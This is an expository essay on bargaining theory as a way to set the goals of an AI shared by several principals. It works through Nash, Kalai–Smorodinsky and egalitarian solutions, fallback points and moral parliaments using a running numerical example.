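# Bargaining and moral parliaments as ways to set the goals of a shared AI

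## What does it mean to give a shared AI a bargain as its target?

A shared AI acts on behalf of more than one person, group or institution, called its principals. Its builders give it a target, which is the goal or policy it should pursue. They have to decide what the AI should do when its principals want different things. One proposal is to make the target the policy that the principals would agree on in a fair negotiation. This idea comes from bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating.

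Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gave the problem an early formal treatment. He describes two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful system together, and a couple whose domestic robot receives conflicting commands. In both cases, several principals share one machine, and no policy is every principal's first choice. Better engineering alone will not remove this conflict. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, and still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of another.

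### Ana and Ben

For example, two people, Ana and Ben, might share an AI with a fixed capacity, such as a number of computing hours a day. Ana gets a share x of that capacity and Ben gets the rest, 1 − x. Every hour helps Ana's projects equally, so her utility is x. Each additional hour helps Ben less than the one before, so his utility is √(1 − x).

Utility here is a number for how much a party values an outcome. The differences between these numbers are meaningful, and a party ranks lotteries by their average utility. Ben's curve therefore describes his attitude to risk. A quarter of the capacity gives him √0.25 = 0.5, the same utility he would expect from a coin flip between all of it and none. Ana needs half the capacity to value it as much as the coin flip. We can't conclude that Ana at 0.5 is as well off as Ben at 0.5, because each party's scale has its own zero and unit.

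| Share x for Ana | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These pairs belong to the feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities that some policy of the AI could give the parties. Some of these combinations are wasteful. If a tenth of the capacity is left unused and Ana and Ben split the rest evenly, she gets 0.45 and he gets 0.67, less than each would have at x = 0.5. The set also includes lotteries, because Critch assumes that the AI can draw a random number before it starts and then commit permanently to a policy based on the result. A coin flip between "everything for Ana" and "everything for Ben" is worth 0.5 to each of them, whereas the even split gives Ana 0.5 and Ben 0.71.

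A policy is efficient (economists say Pareto efficient) when no other policy makes one party better off without making another worse off. If the AI uses its whole capacity, every value of x is efficient, even x = 0, where Ana gets nothing. A larger x helps Ana and hurts Ben, and a smaller x does the reverse. Because Ben's curve bends, any lottery over different splits gives him less than a definite split with the same average share for Ana. Efficiency therefore rules out waste but doesn't settle how to divide the capacity between Ana and Ben.

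Critch proves that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. For Ana and Ben, equal weights lead to x = 0.75, while the even split corresponds to a weight of about 0.41 on her utility and 0.59 on his. Anyone who picks an efficient policy has implicitly picked weights, but efficiency alone doesn't determine which weights to pick. Ana and Ben are an easy case for this method in one respect, because they expect the same results from any given policy. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a similar example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice and Bob hold different beliefs about the cake they are about to see, and Critch and Russell prove that an agent which applies fixed weights as its observations come in can then be inefficient.

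The fallback, or disagreement point, narrows the choice. It is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose that without an agreement the AI stays switched off and both get 0. Then any split strictly between 0 and 1 is better for both than no deal. If Ben could instead rent his own machine, worth 0.5 to him, he would refuse every x above 0.75. Bargaining theory has several rules for choosing among the remaining splits. The best known, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback.

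### Three things called bargaining

The word "bargain" covers procedures that have little in common in practice, and an argument for one may not support another. The word "party" must therefore be broad too, covering any participant in the bargain, whether a principal, a representative, or even a moral theory.

In much of the technical work, a designer estimates the parties' utilities, fixes a fallback and computes the policy that a formula selects, without any negotiation between the parties. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys training methods of this kind for language models, including one called Pessimistic Nash Bargaining. According to the survey, these methods improve fairness and keep one group from dominating, but the results depend strongly on the designer's choice of formula. The survey also describes separate research on parties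 who misreport their preferences to sway the finished model. The same problem arises if the designer has to ask Ana and Ben for their utilities, because Ben has a reason to misreport his if he knows how his answer will change x.

If the principals actually negotiate, in person or through AI delegates, the talks can fail, whereas a formula always yields a bargain so long as some feasible policy improves on the fallback. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes AI agents that mediate supply contracts, radio spectrum allocation, legal disputes and diplomacy by proposing a division that each side can accept or reject. Critch expects failure to become more likely as the process gets more complicated, because tired negotiators give up and go their own way.

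The paper on go-betweens uses the Nash solution as its benchmark and cites a result that rational players who take turns making offers converge on it. A designer could use this result to argue that the formula gives the parties the outcome they would have reached by negotiating. That argument depends on the assumption of rational play, so it is not a forecast of what two governments would sign.

The third use of the word comes from moral philosophy. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider a single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and she acts on what the delegates would decide after negotiating. Ana and Ben would then represent two theories that the same person is weighing. Neither theory could leave and buy its own machine,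 so whoever sets up the parliament has to stipulate what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

Some proposals mix these procedures. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper, includes a "virtual bargaining" prompt that has a language model list everyone a situation involves and the possible ways of handling it, then simulate how those people would negotiate if they were rational and sought mutual benefit. This takes little enough computation for everyday decisions, but because the real people involved don't take part in the negotiation, they can't correct the model's idea of what they want.

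### Why anyone proposes it

Critch's case for a bargain starts with what happens if two states cannot agree on what a joint system should do. Each may build its own, and the resulting arms race would leave less time to check that either system is safe. In his view, whose values a jointly owned system ought to serve matters only if both sides find joint ownership attractive, since otherwise the system will never exist.

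The example shows what "attracts" means. Suppose Ana and Ben drop the shared AI and race for the whole capacity, with even odds. Each then expects 0.5. A split of x = 0.6 gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.63, so both prefer it to the race. Any split between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both at least as well off as racing. If haste makes the winner's machine worse or more dangerous, the range of acceptable splits grows.

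The same arithmetic shows two weak points. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of winning the race, and both know it. She refuses anything under 0.9, Ben accepts anything up to 0.99, and she gets nearly everything in the bargain. Suppose instead that each privately expects to win with 90% probability. Ana still demands at least 0.9, but Ben now rejects any x above 0.19, so no split satisfies them both. The promise of peace holds for principals with fairly realistic views of what a fight would bring, but it doesn't guarantee decent terms.

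A second attraction is that the parties need not agree about right and wrong. Critch considers it unrealistic to hope that someone will find an ethical principle so compelling that everybody accepts it at once. Even if Ana is convinced that her projects matter morally and Ben's do not, she can still compare an offered split with her fallback and accept it. The parties do have to accept a procedure, and it is a separate question whether their agreement makes the outcome right or only keeps the peace.

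John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering a person tempted to build her own values into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. John gives three reasons she might hold back: others have more power over the outcome than she does, imposing her values would be coercive, and if many people tried it, they would race each other and destroy much of what they were racing for. His next-best option is a process that responds to everything each person values, and he names bargaining theory as one attempt to capture that ideal. Unlike majority rule, such a process would leave some room for unusual things that only a few people value. The argument is strongest for people who doubt they would win. Someone confident of victory and untroubled by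 coercion has only the damage from the race to weigh, and may decide to accept it.

### Will anyone face the choice?

In practice, a company that makes AI may never decide which set of values the AI should pursue. Such a company today trains a base model, turns it into several specialised versions and sells them for a vast number of uses. Most of the work is tasks that customers have ordered, and customers would leave a model that kept putting a grand moral plan ahead of their instructions. The company's managers respond to demand, regulation and reputation. If Ana and Ben can each rent a copy, they can trade with one another without anyone having to choose x.

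The doubt seems right for products of this sort, or at least right enough that a bargained target would be of little use. It is much weaker for a project that several states or firms own together, because they have to decide how it will treat their disagreements before they can found it. Critch and Russell have treaties and joint ventures in mind as well as robots.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, includes in its draft constitution a rule for choosing the AI's target. It proposes a project with nine founding states: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.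 They include decisions on "alignment targets", the fundamental parts of the document that sets out how the model should behave. Setting the target would therefore require the United States and at least five other founders.

These states would also have fallbacks and something to offer. The United States would gain help with costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Countries that make essential equipment for chip factories could threaten to withhold it. For the others, the alternative to joining is an American AGI over which they have little control, and Forethought counts total disempowerment as the worst case. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, which is a reason to want several governments to control it instead of one.

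Forethought labels the constitution a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. It shows only that a joint project would have to face the choice, not that states will found one. Governments have arranged something more modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would hold a first meeting by November. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists the subjects as AI safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions, and does not mention a jointly owned AI among them.

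## Which agreement counts as the fair one?

Three rules are the usual starting points for choosing among the splits that Ana and Ben both prefer to no agreement.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the product rule now named after Nash. In 1953, Raiffa suggested a different rule for arbitrators, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have had. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) later derived Raiffa's rule from a set of conditions. The egalitarian solution, which gives every party the same absolute gain, goes back to *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977).

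In the formulas below, u and v are the utilities that a policy gives Ana and Ben, and u₀ and v₀ are their fallbacks. U is the most Ana could get from any policy that gives Ben at least v₀, and V is the corresponding maximum for Ben.

| Solution | Formula | Ana's share x | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | the largest (u − u₀)(v − v₀) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the largest gains with (u − u₀)/(U − u₀) = (v − v₀)/(V − v₀) | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
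| Egalitarian | the largest gains with u − u₀ = v − v₀ | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

With both fallbacks at 0, the Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). Squaring this expression doesn't move its peak, and x²(1 − x) peaks at x = 2/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum. Each maximum is 1, so x = √(1 − x), which holds at x = 0.618. The egalitarian solution leads to the same equation, but only because the two maxima are equal. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gets the same numbers for a tariff negotiation in which the European Union and a candidate country have utilities of these shapes.

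The Nash split lies between the egalitarian split and x = 0.75, the split with the highest total utility. According to *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* (Rachmilevitch, 2015), the Nash solution lies between the other two solutions in every two-party problem.

### What each solution gives up

Nash derived the product rule from conditions, or axioms, that an agreement should meet, and proved that no other rule meets them all. Others changed the conditions and arrived at other rules. Kıbrıs notes that people can read such a condition as a description of how negotiators behave, as Nash did, or as a standard for an arbitrator. A designer who computes an AI's target is in the arbitrator's position, and needs a reason to want each condition as well as evidence that negotiators tend to satisfy it.

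| Condition | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: nobody could gain without a loss to someone else | yes | yes, with two parties | not always |
| Symmetry: parties in mirror-image positions get the same | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of units: rescaling one party's utility leaves the policy unchanged | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties did not choose changes nothing | yes | no | yes |
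| Restricted monotonicity: new options hurt nobody if each party's maximum stays the same | no | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity: new options never hurt anybody | no | no | yes |

The egalitarian solution can waste capacity. Suppose Ben has no use for more than a quarter of it, so his utility never rises above 0.5. The solution then gives each person a gain of 0.5, although Ana could have 0.75 without taking anything from Ben.

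Symmetry gives each party equal weight, however many people it represents. Nash justified it by assuming that both bargainers were equally skilled. He also assumed that they were highly rational and knew each other's tastes. Designers who want one party to count for more can drop symmetry, keep Nash's other conditions, and raise each party's gain to a power that reflects its weight.

Independence of units matters because each party's scale has its own unit. Doubling all of Ben's numbers does not change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits, but it raises Ana's share under the egalitarian solution from 0.62 to 0.83. The egalitarian solution therefore makes sense only if someone can defend a common scale for the two parties.

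### Why Nash's conditions lead to a product

Nash's proof starts from the split with the largest product, x = 0.667, and rescales both utilities so that this split is worth exactly 1 to each party. Independence of units permits this rescaling. At (1, 1), the product is 1 and the sum is 2.

No feasible policy can now have a sum above 2. If one did, the AI could run a lottery between that policy and the split at (1, 1). With a small enough chance of picking that policy, the lottery's product would be above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) was chosen as the point with the largest product. For Ana and Ben, the rescaled sum is about 1.97 at the even split and 1.99 at x = 0.75.

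Next, we enlarge the set of feasible options into one that is symmetric between the parties and extends up to the line where their utilities sum to 2. Efficiency and symmetry require choosing (1, 1) from this larger set. The real options include (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it must be chosen from them too. In the original units, (1, 1) is the split with the largest product.

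The final step is the controversial one, because it takes an agreement that would be fair if the AI had a larger set of options and applies it to the options the AI has. Nash defended this step by arguing that if two rational people would settle on a certain agreement anyway, they should be willing to promise beforehand not to pursue some of the other agreements, which would leave them with the smaller set.

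But suppose a regulator forbids any split that gives Ana more than two-thirds of the capacity. The Nash solution stays at x = 0.667, so Ana gets the most the cap permits while Ben gets 58% of his maximum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from 0.618 to 0.48, because Ana's maximum has fallen and Ben's has not. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects more generally that Nash's condition requires the same agreement even when removing options has changed the balance of bargaining power. His defence works better when both parties gave up the options willingly than when an outsider took them from one party.

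Ana and Ben may also disagree about the rule itself, since she does better under Nash and he does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs describes a game, devised by van Damme, in which each party names a rule. If the rules conflict, the game removes every option that would give a party more than its own rule gave it, and the parties apply both rules to what remains. As these steps repeat in the example, Ana's rule keeps producing x = 0.667, while Ben's produces 0.618, then 0.644, then 0.656, approaching 0.667, so he gains nothing by naming it. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither party gains by departing alone), in which both parties name the Nash solution. But the game works by removing options, and Nash's solution withstands such removals because it satisfies his condition. Someone who rejects that condition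 has little reason to accept the game as a fair way to settle the dispute.

### Why diminishing returns cost Ben

Ben's fallback is no worse than Ana's, but he gets only a third of the capacity under the Nash solution because his utility curve bends. At the even split, moving one percentage point of capacity from Ben to Ana raises her utility by 2% and lowers his by 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. It keeps rising until the two percentages are equal, at x = 0.667.

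The curve also describes how much risk each of them will accept. Suppose an even split has been proposed and Ana demands 0.6 instead. She will hold out for 0.6 if the chance that the talks collapse is below 17%. Ben will hold out for the even split only if that chance is below 11%. Ana will accept the greater risk, which gives her an advantage.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also penalises Ben, but less, leaving him 38% of the capacity. If his returns did not diminish, all three solutions would divide the capacity evenly. Kıbrıs reports that under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party always does at least as well when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

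Whether this is fair depends on why the curve bends. If Ben's projects run out of useful work sooner than Ana's, it seems reasonable to give more of the capacity to her. If he is cautious because he is poor and can't survive a bad outcome, the rule gives him less because of his poverty. The utility numbers are the same in both cases, and none of the three formulas uses any other information about Ben.

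Ben could also falsely report that his utility rises evenly with his share. If the designer believes him, the Nash solution gives him half. Kıbrıs cites a proof that, under the Nash solution, each party does best to report the straightest utility curve compatible with its known preferences, whatever the other party reports. If both do so when dividing a single good, such as the AI's capacity, they receive equal shares. A designer who relies on such reports may therefore end up with an even split regardless of the true curves.

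### When the AI becomes more capable

The Nash solution can leave a party worse off when the AI improves. In this example, the AI has three plans to choose from instead of a capacity to divide. Ana's favourite is worth 1 to her and 0 to Ben, Ben's favourite is worth 0 to her and 1 to him, and a joint plan is worth 0.75 to each. The AI can also do nothing, which is the fallback and is worth 0 to each, or run a lottery over any of these options. All three bargaining solutions select the joint plan.

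The table shows what happens after two alternative upgrades. One adds a plan worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben, and the other adds a plan worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben. Each pair lists Ana's utility first, then Ben's.

| Solution | Before | New plan at (1, 0.7) | New plan at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.70 | 1, 0.60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.77 | 1.09, 0.55 |
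| Egalitarian | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.75 |

The plan at (1, 0.7) lowers Ben's Nash payoff from 0.75 to 0.70, even though the upgraded AI could have made both parties better off than before. This happens because the upgrade changes the rate at which the AI can trade one party's utility for the other's. Before the upgrade, Ben lost three units for each unit Ana gained beyond 0.75. Afterwards he loses only 0.3, so the product of their utilities rises when he gives up some of his for hers.

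A supporter of the Nash solution can reply that a party should concede more when doing so helps the other so much. Here, Ana gains a third and Ben loses about 7%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has a drawback, because reaching 0.77 each requires a lottery with a 77% chance of the new plan and a 23% chance of Ben's favourite, under which Ana gets nothing.

The reply is less convincing if Ben has a say over upgrades, because he then has a reason to block one that could have helped everybody. Agreeing on terms beforehand doesn't remove this incentive. If the parties bargain while the upgrade has an even chance of arriving, the Nash policy for the combined problem is still to follow the joint plan if it doesn't arrive and the new plan if it does. Ben would have consented to the lower figure, but he would still prefer the upgrade to fail. The drop is therefore a practical fault in a joint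 project whose members can slow each other down, though it matters less if the AI improves regardless of what they do.

Kalai–Smorodinsky does not protect Ben from every upgrade either. If the new plan is worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben, her maximum doubles, and giving each party the same fraction of their maximum leaves him with 0.55, less than the 0.60 he gets under Nash. Restricted monotonicity covers only upgrades that leave every party's maximum unchanged, and a more capable AI will probably raise some maximums. The egalitarian solution keeps Ben at 0.75 or above in both cases, but it requires comparing the parties' utilities on a common scale. A designer who insists that no upgrade may hurt any party has to make that comparison.

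### Three or more parties

The Nash solution extends easily to more parties, because the formula multiplies all their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail with three. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, gave an example, adapted here to Ana, Ben and a third principal, Chloe. The AI can run a project worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben, or one worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Either project is worth 1 to Chloe. Each party's maximum is therefore 1, so equal fractions of those maximums are equal utilities. But Chloe benefits whichever project runs, so her expected utility is the sum of Ana's and Ben's. All three can be equal only at zero, so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution the AI does nothing.

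This total failure depends on the AI being unable to withhold Chloe's benefit. If the AI can withhold it, each party gets 0.5 when the AI tosses a coin to choose the project and withholds half of Chloe's benefit. This is still wasteful, because under the Nash solution the AI tosses the same coin and Chloe keeps her full 1.

Roth also proved that with three or more parties, no solution is efficient, symmetric and monotone in the restricted sense. In the example, efficiency requires that Chloe get 1. Suppose the AI gains new options and can deliver any combination of utilities in which no party gets more than 1 and the total is at most 2. The three parties' positions are now interchangeable, so an efficient and symmetric solution gives each of them 2/3. Chloe's utility falls from 1 to 2/3 even though the AI can do more and nobody's maximum has changed.

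*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) keeps efficiency and symmetry by requiring only a narrower form of monotonicity. Its solution first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. For Ana, Ben and Chloe this gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as the Nash solution. Situations like Chloe's should be common in a project with many member states, since some will benefit from almost anything the AI does.

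In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) build the Nash product into a score for algorithms that search for compromises between parties, such as a regulator who wants safe drone routes and an operator who wants cheap ones. They point out that an average over the parties can look good when one party does very well and another gets almost nothing. A product falls sharply in that case. They tested with at most three decision makers.

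A system may still fail to find the policy that its chosen formula selects. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* presents a model that proposes divisions without knowing the full range of efficient outcomes. The model reached 99% of the Nash benchmark on artificial data, but 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations.

### Taking turns to make offers

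The conditions are one argument for the Nash solution. Another starts from how rational people would haggle. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two players who divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles, and the game continues without a deadline. They have a reason to agree because delay makes them worse off. In one version, a share received a round later is worth a fraction δ of the same share now.

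A rational proposer offers just enough that the responder gains nothing by waiting. Suppose whoever proposes can expect to keep a share m. The responder could reject the offer, propose in the next round and keep m then, which is worth δm today. The proposer therefore offers δm and keeps the rest, so m = 1 − δm, which gives m = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 53% and the other player 47%, and they agree immediately. As δ approaches 1, both shares approach a half.

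Small changes to the procedure can reverse the first proposer's advantage. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. The second player then gets the larger share, though the gap between the shares still vanishes as δ approaches 1.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) linked this game to Nash's formula. In one model the players are impatient, and in the other they fear that a rejection will end the talks. In both, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible.

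The example of Ana and Ben shows why. If each rejection carries a 10% risk that the talks collapse and both get 0, Ana proposes x = 0.70 on her turns and Ben proposes x = 0.63 on his. Each proposal makes the other party indifferent between accepting it and risking a collapse for the chance to propose next. Each party's utility is therefore 10% lower under the other's proposal than under their own. The product of their utilities is the same at both proposals, so the proposals lie on opposite sides of its peak. With a 1% risk, the proposals are 0.670 and 0.663, and they approach the peak at 0.667 as the risk shrinks further.

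This result assumes that both parties are under the same pressure. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each value every unit of capacity equally, but each round of delay reduces the capacity's value by 1% for Ana and 2% for Ben. The same reasoning gives Ana about 67% of the capacity, whoever proposes first. Making the rounds shorter doesn't help Ben if he still loses twice as much per round as she does. He contributes as much and wants the capacity as much as before, but he gets less because he loses more by waiting. Rubinstein found that when each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer who loses even slightly less than the other takes everything.

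Real bargainers are less ruthless than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that rational calculation, learning and fairness all influenced the outcome. The analysis had to allow for a tendency to refuse lopsided offers to account for how far players departed from the theory.

A government that urgently needs the system is in Ben's position when it negotiates with one that can wait. A designer can ignore impatience by using the symmetric Nash formula. But the designer can't claim that the formula reproduces what these governments would have agreed on by themselves, because the more patient one would have gotten a better deal.

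Moral theories don't actually negotiate. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash solution to them, but calls the idea that they bargain only a metaphor. A moral theory can't grow impatient or fear that talks will collapse, so Rubinstein's game gives no reason to use the Nash solution for a moral parliament. The case for using it there has to rest on Nash's conditions or on how sensible its recommendations are.

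## What should happen if the principals fail to agree?

All three solutions measure each party's gain relative to its fallback. So far the fallback has been an AI that stays off, worth 0 to both Ana and Ben. The table shows Ana's share x under other fallbacks, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| If they fail to agree | Fallback (Ana, Ben) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
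| The AI stays off | 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Ana has a small machine of her own | 0.3, 0 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.775 |
| Ben has a machine of his own | 0, 0.5 | 0.411 | 0.406 | 0.323 |
| A coin flip gives one of them everything | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.630 | 0.618 |
| Each gets half the capacity | 0.5, 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the fallback is to have the AI off, the bargaining solutions differ by about five percentage points. Changing the fallback can change Ana's share under the Nash solution by up to 36 percentage points. None of the Nash conditions listed earlier determines the fallback, so someone has to choose it.

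A better fallback helps a party because the product uses each party's gain over its fallback. At x = 0.667, Ben's utility is 0.577. That is a gain of 0.577 over a fallback of 0, but only 0.077 over a fallback of 0.5. When his gain is that small, moving a little capacity to him raises the product by a large percentage.

In the bottom row, the fallback is an even split, which is efficient. An efficient fallback is also the agreement, whichever bargaining solution the designer chooses.

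### Carrying on as before, or switching off

If a shared AI is already running, the obvious fallback is for it to carry on as before. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a machine learning version of this, which treats each change to a model's parameters as a bargain among the tasks the model is learning, with no change as the fallback.

Keeping the status quo if talks fail protects whoever is already doing well. If the AI now gives Ana 90% of its capacity, that division is efficient, meaning any change that helps Ben hurts Ana, so he can't bargain her share down. Principals who expect this rule also have a reason to grab capacity before the talks begin.

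The outcome also depends on what the AI does during the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give the example of wage talks during a strike, where the relevant fallback is what each side receives while the strike lasts. Similarly, if the AI keeps serving Ana while she and Ben argue, she has little reason to settle.

Switching the AI off favours the party that needs it least, although it looks more neutral. Suppose Ana has come to depend on the AI, and losing it would leave her worse off by as much as the whole capacity is worth to her. Her fallback is then −1 instead of 0, and her Nash share drops from two-thirds to one-third. Both parties therefore have a reason to claim they could manage well without the AI.

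The parties may also doubt that anyone would turn the AI off. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of two people who must trade food and water or die. Neither would let the talks fail, so it is unclear whether "both die" can count as the default. The post also describes negotiators who try to move the default in their favour, for example by claiming that they need help to restrain a reckless president.

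### Separate systems

If each principal can build its own AI, the fallback is what those separate systems would be worth to them. This favours whoever has the chips, money and engineers. It also rewards investment in a system that nobody will use. If Ben acquires a machine worth 0.5 to him, his utility under the Nash solution rises from 0.58 to 0.77, even if the machine stands idle after the deal. He gains overall if paying for the machine lowers his utility by less than 0.19. Ana can make a similar calculation, so the bargain would give its members a reason to start a small arms race, which it was meant to prevent.

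This incentive is weaker if the machine is only an exit option. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish three ways in which talks can fail: they can go on forever, an outside event can end them, or one party can leave and take its best alternative. In their model, the prospect of stalemate or of an outside breakdown determines the fallback. The option of leaving only guarantees a party a minimum, so it has no effect unless it is better than what that party would get by bargaining.

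It matters a lot to Ben whether his machine is an exit option or a fallback. Suppose he can have it only by leaving for good, and both parties get 0 while the talks continue. The bargain would give him 0.577 anyway, which is more than the 0.5 the machine is worth to him, so his threat to leave isn't credible and x stays at 0.667. If he can run the machine while he negotiates, it is his fallback, and x falls to 0.411. With a better machine, worth 0.7, he would get exactly 0.7 if it is an exit option, which puts x at 0.51, compared with 0.27 if it is his fallback.

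Binmore and colleagues warn that this result depends on when a party can walk out. In their model, a party can do so only after rejecting an offer itself, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, several outcomes become possible, including some in which an ultimatum works.

With more than two parties, "each builds its own" also assumes that nobody teams up. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise between agents who cannot communicate, gives an example with three parties. Acting alone, they get 5, 5 and 15, because the third benefits from what the other two do for themselves. If all three cooperate, they get 6, 6 and 17. But if only the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. Setting the third party's fallback at 15 therefore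 gives it more than it could keep if the other two negotiated with each other.

Some machine-learning methods use the outcome of competition as the fallback. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) trains a model on several objectives. It first lets the objectives compete until they reach an approximate equilibrium, and then looks for changes that improve on that equilibrium for every objective. The designers can find the fallback by running the competition. Governments can't do the same, because they would have to go through an arms race before bargaining.

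### Conflict

If the fallback is a race or a war, its outcome depends directly on the principals' strength. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics describe two siblings who must divide an inheritance of ten euros. If they went to court, they would waste seven euros on lawyers. The sibling with the more influential lawyer would get two euros, and the other would get one. With court as the fallback, the Nash solution divides the seven saved euros evenly, so the siblings get 5.50 and 4.50.

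Esteban and Sákovics think this understates the stronger sibling's power. Once the siblings have conceded two euros to the stronger and one to the weaker, they still have to divide the other seven, and the stronger sibling would have the same advantage in a dispute over those. If they settle each smaller dispute in the same way, the stronger sibling ends up with 6.67 euros and the weaker with 3.33. The Nash solution therefore reduces the effect of unequal strength in this case but doesn't remove it.

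Conflict may also be far worse than having no AI at all. Suppose a war would harm Ana and Ben each by ten times what the whole capacity is worth to them. Ana's Nash share is then 0.74. If the war would harm Ben by twenty times as much as the capacity is worth to him, and Ana still by ten, her share rises to 0.93. Ben gets only 7% of the capacity because he has more to lose from a war that neither wants. Even an honest forecast of a war nobody has threatened produces this result. Whether a party may deliberately make conflict worse for the other is a separate question.

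### The worst point for everyone

Moral theories can't build machines or fight, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for fallbacks that don't require predicting what the parties would do without an agreement. These include a lottery over the theories' favourite options, "doing nothing", and doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Another is the worst point, which assigns each party the lowest utility it could get from any available option. For Ana and Ben this is (0, 0), the same as if the AI stays off.

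The worst point depends on which options are listed, including ones that nobody wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a grant-maker who is unsure whether to accept a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals or one that counts only humans. He receives four applications. The last two columns assume that he splits his confidence evenly between the two theories, and show the product of their gains over the worst point before and after the fourth application arrives.

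| Application | All animals count | Only humans count | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, the worst point is (10, 0) and the money goes to eradicating the disease. Adding the experiments as an option moves the worst point to (−50, 0), and the money goes to the cash transfers instead, even though the experiments have no chance of being funded. The theory on which the experiments are terrible does worse merely because somebody proposed them. A party to a shared AI could exploit this by proposing plans that are terrible for its rivals.

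Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose to fix this by taking each party's worst point from the efficient options only, which excludes the rat experiments. But a determined party can get around that restriction. Suppose the AI learns a plan worth −1 to Ana and 1.05 to Ben. The plan is efficient because no other option gives Ben that much. It lowers Ana's worst point to −1 and cuts her Nash share from two-thirds to one-third, although the plan is only slightly better for Ben than having all the capacity.

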